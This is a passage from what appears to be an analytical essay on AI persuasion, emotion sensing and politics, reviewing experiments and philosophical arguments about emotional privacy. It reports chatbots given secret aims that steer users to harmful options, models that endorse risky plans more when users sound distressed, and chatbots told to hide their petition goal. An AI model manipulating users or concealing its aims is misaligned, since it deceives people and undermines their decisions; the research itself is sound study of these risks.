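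Fear appeals were linked to failed persuasion, but this is only a correlation. The model might have used fear more on people who were already resisting its arguments, which would make fear look less effective than it is. Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to another. The model worked from text alone, with no estimates of people's emotions, so its messages targeted fear or guilt without any information about whether the person was already frightened. A campaign with that information might do better or worse.

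### An adviser with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger effects. The 233 participants considered imaginary problems, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a tracker that looked cheap but needed a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

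A neutral version of the adviser had instructions to help the user. A manipulative version had a secret points system that awarded 100 points for moving the user towards one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. On the personal problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to the manipulative adviser, compared with 12.8% for the neutral one. For purchases, the paper's results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%, while its abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, but the gap is large either way.

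A third version of the adviser, which had the same hidden aim plus a list of established psychological tactics, led people to harmful options no more often than the version with the hidden aim alone. Similarly, Akbulut and colleagues' model did about as well on policy without orders to manipulate as with them, so giving a chatbot a goal may be enough to make it manipulative.

The neutral adviser steered people towards the good option, so the gap combines the harm one adviser did with the help the other gave. A group with no adviser would have separated the two effects. The products were also nameless and imaginary, and changing a rating cost nobody any money. On the other hand, Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, some of whom might have been easier to exploit.

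This trial involved no emotion sensing either. Both advisers received the participant's scores from a ten-question personality test, and the manipulative one was also told to reason about the participant's emotions during the conversation. Because both advisers had the scores, the trial can't show how much the scores contributed. Many participants were also responding to somebody else's problem, written in advance, so the advisers had little real emotion to read.

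### Distress in the user's own words

An adviser can also mislead an emotional user even when nobody has given it a hidden aim. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, August 2026) reports a test of six commercial models with 324 scripted conversations. In one script, a 29-year-old office worker has about 500 followers, earns about $75 a month from essays and wants to quit to write full-time. In the others, the user plans to expand an online shop with a loan or to move abroad.

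Each story came in three versions. The user gave all the facts in one message, spread them over several messages, or spread them out in the same way while also expressing feelings such as burnout or desperation. Another model then scored how strongly each reply encouraged the plan, from 0 to 100. The average was 12.2 for the single message, 18.6 for the calm series and 31.5 for the distressed one. The two multi-message versions had the same facts and number of messages, so the 12.9-point difference between them comes from the expressions of distress.

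The increase was significant for five of the six models. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 25.0 to 47.6 and GPT-5.5 from 8.0 to 21.2, so paying for a company's best model didn't guarantee steadier advice. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 10.1 to 6.9, but the change was not significant.

Even an average of 31.5 is fairly cautious. Two human coders agreed reasonably well with the software about which replies were more encouraging, but their scores were about 24 points higher, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact numbers. The users were simulated, so the study can't show whether real people would quit their jobs. It also didn't involve emotion sensing, because the users expressed the emotion in their own words.

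It's hard to call this manipulation in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's sense, because nobody is trying to subvert the user's decision. On Klenk's view, a company that knew about the pattern and ignored it might still be manipulating its users through carelessness. If models respond the same way to political questions, which this test did not include, a chatbot would agree with Maria more when she was frightened than when she was calm.

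### Switching the sensing on and off

None of these experiments tested the same persuader with and without access to readings of people's emotions. At least two small trials have come close to making that comparison.

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people a virtual-reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held on a subject such as education or the cost of living. The model received the readings in two of the four conversations. During the first two conversations, one with the readings and one without, participants didn't know that the model could receive them.

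In those first two conversations, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the readings and 2.33 when it did not. Across the whole session, people also shifted towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%). Sensing increased the average shift by 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.07.

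However, when the researchers in the trial withheld the readings, they also removed the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it. An earlier test gives some idea of the separate effects of the readings and the instructions. Judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly every reply when the model had both the readings and an instruction to use them, but in only 15% with the instruction alone and 3% with the readings alone. This test didn't measure persuasion.

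The model may have persuaded people simply by sounding more certain. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off. The instruction to respond to a stream of numbers might have caused this drop whatever the numbers were. The readings were also crude, since the headset reported heart rate only once a second, and pupils respond to light as well as to feeling. A better trial would secretly give the model another person's readings in some conversations. If the model were just as persuasive in those conversations, the benefit would not come from tracking how the listener felt.

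The other trial found no overall benefit. In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution*, Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues (2025) had 42 university students talk about sleep and coffee with NAO, a small humanoid robot. For one group, software estimated the student's emotion from a transcript of their speech, and the robot chose a line and eye colour to match. For the other, the robot followed a neutral script with its eye lights off.

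Students found the adaptive robot more empathetic, but on the whole it didn't bring them closer to its views. The paper describes one exception as significant, a rise in agreement that moderate coffee drinking helps students perform. But the reported p-value is 0.158, well above the usual limit of 0.05.

With so few students, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Buracchio and colleagues also excluded 8 of the 27 students in the adaptive group, five because of technical faults and three because the robot matched their emotions too poorly. Removing the worst readings should have favoured the adaptive robot, yet it still showed no clear advantage. Like the headset trial, this one changed more than the sensing, because the neutral robot never used emotional language. A fairer comparison would have used a robot that chose its emotional lines at random.

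Seeming more empathetic doesn't necessarily make a machine more persuasive. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people talked to one of eight chatbots with different personalities and then decided how much of €10 to give to charity. They gave more when they felt more empathy and trust, but the chatbot's personality made no significant difference to donations.

### Whether people notice

If hiding the influence is part of what makes it manipulative, telling people about it should help. Wei and colleagues told participants halfway through the session that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupils. Sensing raised the chatbot's persuasiveness rating by 1.42 points before the announcement and by only 0.33 afterwards. But there was no clear sign that sensing changed people's opinions any less. One participant knew the chatbot had the readings but "couldn't really tell what it was doing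 with it". Since the announcement always came at the same point, the smaller increase in ratings might also reflect tiredness or familiarity.

Most participants in Sabour and colleagues' trial did not notice that the adviser was working against them. For purchases, 86.8% of those with the manipulative adviser found it helpful, compared with 97.5% of those with the neutral one. Only 13.2% mentioned signs of a hidden motive. That share rose to 28.9% when the adviser also had the list of psychological tactics. The tactics made the adviser's motive easier to notice but did not lead more people to harmful options.

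Noticing a tactic doesn't always make people object to it. In another of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, 1,137 people read a chatbot's reply to a farewell. They rated a "one more thing" reply as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it made them no more inclined to give up the app or complain. Begging and physical restraint put off many more people. The tactic that kept users longest was therefore also among the least likely to drive customers away, so companies have little commercial reason to drop it.

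The British public is still worried about manipulation. Bakir and colleagues held ten focus groups, with 46 people in total, on possible uses of emotion-reading technology in homes, cars, workplaces and other everyday settings. Participants mainly raised fears of manipulation when discussing social media and toys that respond to a child's face and voice. In a later representative survey of 2,068 adults, large majorities were concerned about manipulation in both settings, even though the researchers took care to avoid alarming descriptions and included positive statements alongside negative ones.

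These answers are good evidence of what people fear and would be reluctant to accept. They aren't evidence that the technology works, because people were responding to descriptions of it. Asking actual users whether a system had manipulated them wouldn't settle whether it works either, if most found it as helpful as Sabour and colleagues' participants did.

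## Effects on political opinions, petitions and voting

The campaign against the clinic tax might want Maria to think worse of the tax, sign its petition or vote. Persuasion, as political scientists use the term, means changing people's views, while mobilisation means getting them to act on views they already hold. A message that achieves one may not achieve the other. Researchers have run very large experiments on opinions, petitions and turnout, nearly all without estimating how people felt. These experiments show how much a campaign can influence people without emotion data, which gives a baseline for judging whether such data make a campaign more effective.

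### Changing opinions with facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political conversation with chatbots. The experiments collected 76,977 responses from British adults and covered 707 political issues and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model that argued for one side, and rated it again. Averaged across versions of the experiment, the conversation shifted agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group. This figure is the change in the average rating, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

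The researchers gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to focus on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Two psychological techniques did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out personal experiences.

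Models that made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, but they also made more errors. One version of GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one told to use real ones, so falsehood itself didn't seem to help. Maria is unlikely to check 25 claims in nine minutes, even though being able to check them is what makes giving her facts look like rational persuasion.

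Hause Lin and colleagues reported similar results for elections in *Nature* in December 2025. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, mostly among people who had opposed that candidate. In Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, said that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 2.3. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) gives the second figure as 1.51. In Canada and Poland, people who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points.

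When the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Vargiu and Nai note that emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive than factual ones. But the researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts, so emotional appeals had little chance to succeed.

A shift of a few points rarely changes a vote. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the social scientist Lisa Argyle explains that people felt warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own. Someone whose support for Trump rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will still vote for Harris. Party attachment matters less in a local ballot like Maria's. The largest American shift, more than ten points, was among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs.

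### The dispute over personalisation

An emotion estimate is one kind of personal information, so experiments with other kinds suggest how much it might add to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tried several methods of personalisation. The simplest gave the model a person's starting opinion and their written explanation of it. Others added nine details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (plausible range 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the effect of the average conversation, and no method added more than one point. Someone's own reasons for opposing a tax are probably more useful to a persuader than a guess at their mood, so emotion data may well add less than 0.43 points.

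In an earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write short messages on four issues and found no clear benefit from tailoring them to the reader. Messages tailored to the reader's real characteristics shifted opinions by 4.8 points and generic messages by 6.2, a difference small enough to be chance. Messages tailored to the wrong characteristics shifted opinions by 3.1 points, significantly less than the generic messages. Using nine characteristics instead of one made no clear difference. These results are discouraging for emotion sensing, which often misreads people and would therefore send many of them the wrong message.

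*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a single generic one.

Other researchers have reported larger benefits from personalized messages. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. In the first, GPT-3 wrote iPhone ads for different personalities. Extraverts tended to prefer the ad written for extraverts, and there were similar results for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness. In a political test, people divided 100 points among appeals for climate action written for different moral outlooks. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found an advantage for political ads that matched the reader's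 personality.

The most widely discussed result in favour of tailoring has since weakened. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and party. When GPT-4 had these details, it beat human opponents in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties. Salvi and colleagues also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the details than without them.

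That second claim rested on a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The best estimate is still that the details raised the odds of greater agreement by 49%, but the plausible range runs from a 3% fall to a 128% rise. The experiment shows that GPT-4 with personal details is more persuasive than an ordinary human debater, but not how much the details contributed.

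Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what the studies compare and measure. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, correctly tailored messages did 1.7 points better than wrongly tailored ones but 1.4 points worse than the generic message. Neither gap was statistically significant, but they show how comparing matched with mismatched messages can make tailoring look useful when a campaign would do better to send everyone the same good message. Preferring one ad to another is also different from changing one's mind, since an extravert may like the livelier iPhone ad and still not want an iPhone. This objection doesn't apply to the later studies by Matz and colleagues, which used other measures.

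The effect of targeting may also depend on the issue. Hackenburg and Margetts cite an earlier evaluation by Ben Tappin and colleagues in which targeting had a clear advantage on some issues but not on others. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the iPhone study, warned against treating the GPT-4 result as final. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, since they had tested one model with one style of prompt, and they expected others to find some advantage. The later figure of 0.43 points is a small advantage of this kind.

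### Chatbots against expert persuaders

A chatbot that gains little from knowing its audience might still be less persuasive than a person who is good at reading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing chatbots with five groups of human persuaders. The table shows how far each group shifted opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

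| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the issues, had eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. The AI still beat them after the coaching, but by a smaller margin.

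The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People who chatted with the slower version rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their sense of being understood fell too, but only about half as much.

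Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. This is evidence against the idea that sensitivity to the other person wins arguments, at least in writing. However, the canvassers normally meet people face to face, where they can hear hesitation and see annoyance. In the experiment they had to type, which removed most of the emotional signals they are used to.

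These effects fade. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. Earlier studies followed people for only a month or two and found that about a third or more of the effect remained. A campaign that persuaded Maria in spring could not count on much of the effect lasting until an autumn vote.

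### Petitions and donations

Experiments that measure only opinions can't show whether people will act on them, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked people to sign real petitions. Their two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, involved 14,779 British adults. A chatbot talked with people for about seven minutes and tried to persuade them to sign a petition on a subject such as facial recognition, child poverty or protecting trees. The researchers told the models not to reveal this aim. People in a control group talked about a neutral subject, such as recycling, before being asked to sign.

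A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The control group received the same invitation to sign, so these gains come from the conversations rather than the invitation.

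The second experiment compared eight strategies. The most effective, which let the model choose freely among the others, raised signing by 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign came second, at 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones came third, at 20.6. Giving facts about the issue came last, at 16.2.

Emotional activation, in which the model used vivid images and a sense of injustice to arouse empathy and outrage, ranked between the third strategy and the last, so its effect was between 16.2 and 20.6 points. The other three strategies in that range were telling people that they were the kind of person who acts, asking them to imagine regretting not acting, and explaining what one signature can achieve. Judging from the overall result, the four probably averaged about 19 points. Appealing to emotion clearly worked, but it beat plain facts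 by 4.4 points at most and did worse than helping people make a plan. The model had no readings of anyone's emotions, so the result shows the effect of emotional language without emotion sensing.

### Why changing minds and getting signatures differ

The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase their support for a petition but the worst way to get them to sign it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, these correlations are very imprecise, and the true figure could be above 0.5 for the first experiment and close to 0.8 for the second. The strategies also differed much less in their effects on signing than on opinion, which makes any connection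 harder to detect.

A stronger reason to think the two processes differ is that they affected different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters. The researchers found that this pattern was not explained by supporters' opinions already being too favourable to rise further.

Suppose Maria favours the clinic tax, while her brother opposes it but hasn't got round to signing a petition against it. A chatbot that lists the tax's costs might reduce Maria's support from 70 out of 100 to 60, which is a large change but still leaves her unwilling to sign. Her brother learns nothing new from the list, but if the chatbot asks whether he could sign now, before he makes dinner, he may do so without changing his opinion. The list would therefore seem more effective to a campaign that measured opinions,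 and the question would seem more effective to one that counted signatures.

Fundraising shows that some facts can prompt action. In the study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and had a chatbot or a professional canvasser ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the chatbot increased it by 21.3 pence. The chatbot was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, which is different from explaining how serious child poverty is. When the researchers offered people another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they found no remaining effect from either.

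In all these studies, the researchers paid people to take part. Campaigns have to find their own audience, and suppliers of campaign chatbots say that 5 to 10% of people reply to their texts. If everyone who replied were as easy to persuade as the participants in the second petition experiment, 1,000 texts would produce between 10 and 20 extra signatures. If only people who exchanged ten or more texts were that easy to persuade, the figure would be between one and four. People who reply without being paid may also be keener or angrier than average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of getting people to engage may limit campaigns more than the choice of technique does.

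### Getting people to vote

The best-known experiments on voting are older than today's chatbots. In one of them, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. The reminder included a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. About 600,000 others saw the reminder without the pictures of friends, and a similar number saw nothing.

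Robert Bond and colleagues (2012) then checked millions of these users against public records of who had voted. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among those who saw their friends' faces than among those who saw no message. The reminder without the faces had no detectable effect. The researchers estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 as its influence spread from friend to friend. A repeat during the 2012 presidential election also found an increase in turnout among people who saw the message and among their close friends.

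For one person, 0.39 percentage points is a very small effect, roughly one extra voter for every 256 people. It produced so many votes only because Facebook could show the message to 60 million people at almost no cost. The message worked because it used information about who a person's friends were and what they had done, not about how the person felt.

Advertising has even less effect on turnout. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) tested an $8.9 million social media campaign against Donald Trump that ran for eight months in 2020 and covered two million voters in five closely contested states. Overall, the ads had no detectable effect on turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who seemed likely to favour Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who seemed likely to favour Trump. The difference between these changes was only just statistically significant.

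Before a Michigan primary election in 2006, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households a letter that listed whether they and their neighbours had voted in past elections and promised an updated list after this one. Turnout was 8.1 percentage points higher than among households that received nothing, about 20 times the effect of the Facebook message. The comparison is rough because low-turnout primaries leave more room for improvement. The letter probably worked by making people afraid of embarrassment. The researchers didn't need to measure anyone's emotions, because they could rely on most people disliking the idea that their neighbours would find out they hadn't voted.

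### Changing the feed

A platform can also influence people by changing the order of the posts they see, without sending them a political message. In experiments around the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, removed shared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation, according to Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

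Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) had more success by targeting hostile posts. They used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people on X for ten days during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic actions. For one group, the extension moved these posts further down, and people then felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. Another group saw more of these posts, felt colder towards the other party and reported more anger and sadness while using the site.

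Stray and colleagues then ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. For up to six months around the same election, their extension gave each person the normal feed or one of five alternatives. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. The researchers detected no change in well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

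Two of the five feeds reduced polarisation significantly on their own. One moved compassionate or thoughtful posts up and posts containing insults or moral outrage down. This is close to emotion sensing, although the software scored the posts instead of the people reading them. The other added news articles on subjects that interested the user, with no emotional scoring. The feed that promoted thoughtful posts without demoting angry ones did not have a clear effect by itself.

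These changes need not reduce a platform's audience. People spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook but about 20 seconds more on X. The extension only worked on computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so a platform that changed its own feed might have a larger effect. The participants had agreed to take part, but a platform that wanted to make people more hostile could change its feed without asking them, and the results from Piccardi and colleagues' second group suggest that it would have some success.

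### What emotion data add

No published experiment seems to have measured voters' emotions, used the readings to choose among political messages, and compared the results with those of the best single message. A campaign or platform may have run one privately, but without a published trial there is no direct evidence that emotion data add anything to the effect of a good message on opinions, petitions or turnout.

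There are some reasons to think emotion sensing could make political persuasion more effective. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) cites research in which bodily arousal predicted whether people's attitudes would change. Measuring arousal might therefore help a campaign find people it can influence, but it wouldn't show which message to send them. In a virtual-reality trial with 24 people, a chatbot that received heart-rate and pupil readings was more persuasive than one that did not, but the two versions also had different instructions, which may explain the difference. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear in policy conversations were associated with less persuasion, so a campaign that correctly detects anxiety might still choose the wrong message.

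Emotion data could be more useful for choosing whom to contact, since petition campaigns gain most from people who already agree with them. Knowing who sounds annoyed when a tax is mentioned would help a campaign about that tax, though the campaign could simply ask people which side they are on.

A proper trial would draw every group's messages from the same set. One group would receive messages chosen using their own emotion readings, a second messages chosen using a stranger's readings, and a third whichever message had worked best in earlier tests. If about 40% of people would sign a petition anyway and matching messages to their emotions raised that to 41%, the researchers would need roughly 38,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few universities could afford that many paid conversations.

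## How emotion sensing changes communication between people

Maria's brother can also hear that she is worried about the clinic, but in conversation she can tell him that he has misjudged her and ask what he thinks. She can do neither with software that scores her voice for a campaign. Even if the campaign's messages never change a vote, people may treat one another differently once they know that software is analysing their feelings.

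### Talking to agree and talking to get a result

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) distinguished communicative action from strategic action. In communicative action, people decide what to do by reaching an agreement. In strategic action, each person works out how to get the result they want, given what the others are likely to do. Strategic actors still talk, but they do so to gather information or apply pressure.

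As Stahl (2020) explains in *Privacy in Public*, a speaker in communicative action makes claims that others can question. Suppose Maria tells her brother that the town should pay for the clinic. He can challenge the truth of what she says by denying that the clinic needs money, the rightness of her proposal by objecting that the tax to fund it is unfair, or her sincerity by suggesting that she may only care because she is a patient there. She owes him reasons, and their conversation is reciprocal because each can address, interpret, question and answer the other on comparable terms.

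Habermas also described latently strategic action, in which speakers appear to be discussing something but are really trying to produce an effect. The chatbots in the petition experiments did this because the researchers had told them not to reveal that their goal was to get a signature. Habermas accepted that purely communicative action is an ideal, and campaigns have always fallen short of it. But a canvasser who gives Maria reasons has to listen to her reply and may lose the argument.

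Habermas concentrated on speakers, and Stahl extends the idea to listeners. Stahl imagines plain-clothes police officers at an environmental protest, listing who attends and what they say. The officers treat a speaker's arguments as evidence of what she believes and might do next, without considering whether the arguments are right. Emotion sensing can go further and ignore the arguments altogether. Software that scored only her tone would give the same result whatever she said in that tone.

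In Stahl's view, such listening can damage conversation even among people who mean what they say. A speaker who knows about the officers has reason to choose her words partly for them. Her audience can work this out, so they have reason to doubt her sincerity even if she has changed nothing. Likewise, if speakers know that software is used to detect anger, their audience can infer less from a calm voice about how strongly they feel. Stahl is concerned with systematic surveillance that keeps long-term records, and he allows that occasional monitoring may do little harm.

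### Where the exchange stops being mutual

If Maria's brother overhears her asking her phone when the clinic closes, he might say, "You sound worried." She knows how he has interpreted her and can explain that she is only hurrying for a bus. If he then argues against a tax, she knows who is arguing and can hear in his voice how much he cares.

The campaign's software labels Maria "probably anxious" based on the pitch and speed of her voice, although she was not speaking to the campaign. She isn't told about the label, so she can't mention the bus. Later she receives a warning that the clinic will close, with nothing to connect it to her question. The system selected this message because it was likely to get her signature. Maria can ignore the warning, but she can't discuss it with whoever sent it or read the sender's feelings in return.

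A company could make this less one-sided by showing Maria the label and letting her correct it. She would have some control over how the system classified her, though it would still choose messages for their effect on her.

Good salespeople also study customers without telling them, which raises the question of whether software does anything new. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg has similarly asked what is different about a surveillance camera if it is acceptable for someone to watch a street from their window.

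Alexandra Prégent (2026), in her Leiden dissertation *Emotional privacy*, answers that people read emotions in context and can revise their judgements, whereas fully working software would read everyone continuously and in one direction. She compares the change to smartphones, which began as improved telephones and became a different kind of device. She admits that it is almost impossible to say when a technology crosses such a threshold, but assumes that fully working emotion software has crossed it by definition, so it is unclear whether today's error-prone systems have crossed it too. These systems already differ from a salesperson in one respect, because a customer can watch a salesperson's face and ask what they are up to.

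### Expressions as things people do

In *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies*, Prégent (2026) considers what would happen if emotion sensing worked, whereas most criticism concerns its mistakes. Her "ideal" systems combine signals from the face, voice, behaviour and body to infer feelings reliably in real time, and they adjust for individual and cultural differences. Companies that develop emotion recognition often promise more openness and honesty, but she argues that such openness would undermine some valuable kinds of communication.

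She starts from the idea that an emotional expression is often an act as well as a symptom. She draws on the philosopher Andrea Scarantino, who compares expressions to speech. A person can use one to show a feeling, draw attention to something, influence what someone does or commit to a course of action. Someone who smiles warmly at a new colleague may be offering to cooperate, whatever they feel.

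Many of these acts depend on other people not seeing everything a person feels. A teacher hides frustration so that a struggling pupil will keep trying, and a frightened parent speaks calmly to comfort a child. If software displayed the teacher's frustration or the parent's fear, the encouragement and the comfort might stop working. Prégent regards such restraint as part of teaching well or caring for someone, and so doesn't consider it deception.

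Suppose, for example, that Maria's brother shouts at her about the tax. The next day, he lowers his voice and says that he is sorry. He knows that he was wrong and intends not to do it again, but he is still irritated. Normally, Maria would take the apology as an admission and a commitment, and she could see over the following weeks whether he kept to it. If her glasses correctly displayed "irritation, 80%", she might decide that he didn't mean it.

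In Prégent's view, the apology was sincere, because sincerity depends on whether people stand by what they express and act on it over time. They can do that while still feeling some irritation. The software correctly identified a feeling, but Maria used the result to judge whether the apology was sincere, which is a different question. People also express attitudes they are still working towards, as when someone forgives a friend before the resentment has gone. If others judge them by what they feel at that moment, they lose the chance to commit to an attitude before they fully feel it.

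Greater accuracy therefore doesn't justify using the software. It would reduce false labels, but it would also give people more reason to trust the labels over what others are trying to express. Prégent accepts that revealing feelings can prevent harm, for example when someone fakes affection to exploit a vulnerable person. She also accepts that closer scrutiny may be justified in narrow, high-stakes settings with proper accountability.

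One of the invented cases in her dissertation tests that exception. A surgeon in the middle of a custody dispute arrives at work composed, but a hospital monitor displays "Not emotionally ready to proceed" and temporarily stops her from signing orders. Prégent emphasises that the surgeon can no longer keep her private life separate and that her authority is damaged. Patients also have an interest, and a hospital could hardly ignore a reading that reliably predicted surgical errors. But correctly detecting that a surgeon is upset does not show that she will operate badly. The hospital would need evidence linking the two, and her own record might be more informative.

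### When voters judge the feeling instead of the argument

Prégent warns that people might judge a political representative on detected frustration instead of the quality of their argument. Suppose a councillor is defending a clinic tax at a public meeting. When a resident asks for the fourth time where the money will go, she patiently repeats the figures. Viewers' phones correctly show "frustration, 82%". By evening, people are sharing the clip as proof that she despises voters, and hardly anyone is discussing the figures.

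The label doesn't show why she was frustrated. She might have been annoyed with the resident, with a colleague who had mislaid the accounts or with the state of the clinic. None of these would make her figures wrong. In Habermas's terms, she made claims about what was true and right, and her audience responded as if she had only revealed her mood. She could answer a challenge to the figures by producing the accounts, but answering the score is much harder because viewers would score her answer too.

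Voters may reasonably want to know whether a candidate is patient enough for office. But people show patience through how they behave when frustrated, so if she is frustrated and still gives a fourth polite answer, that counts in her favour. Prégent argues more generally that people expect teachers to show patience and judges to stay even-tempered, which are expectations about conduct. Prégent uses the term "affective determinism" for a society that treats detected feelings as the authority on whether someone is sincere, trustworthy or morally good.

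A public apology is a harder case, because it is partly meant to convey remorse. In another of Prégent's scenarios, a minister apologises on television after a teenager is killed, and viewers' apps display "remorse (10%)". Commentators discuss the score instead of the minister's reasons. Politicians have every incentive to fake remorse, so a sceptical voter might welcome the score. But the minister is also speaking for the government, which is due to publish a plan for policing and prevention the next morning. Voters can judge the plan and later check whether the government carried it out. The minister's feelings on camera are weak evidence of whether the plan is good or will be carried out.

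### Whether people would adapt

Prégent considers the objection that social norms would change, as they have with other technologies. People might learn that someone can be irritated and still apologise sincerely, or frustrated and still be right. They would then attach little importance to the scores.

She replies that some social goods cannot exist without room for interpretation. In her view, if detected guilt decided whether an apology counted, people would still say sorry, but they could use an apology only to report guilt, and no longer to commit themselves before they felt it.

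This reply is good if the scores determine what counts, but weaker if people learn to discount them. Couples who have lived together for years can often tell when an apologising partner is still somewhat irritated, and they accept the apology anyway. Visible irritation ruins an apology only if people treat it as decisive, and Prégent herself often attributes the problem to the authority people give the software's interpretation.

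Strangers and institutions may find it harder to adapt than couples, who can draw on years of shared experience. An employer may have only a score on which to base a decision. The lie detector is a discouraging precedent. It records signs of bodily arousal, which have many causes besides lying, yet American government agencies have continued to use it despite decades of scientific criticism. The danger Prégent describes therefore seems greatest where scores feed into formal decisions. An experiment could test for the same danger in everyday communication by showing people the same apology with and without an emotion score and asking whether they accept it.

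### Performing for the software

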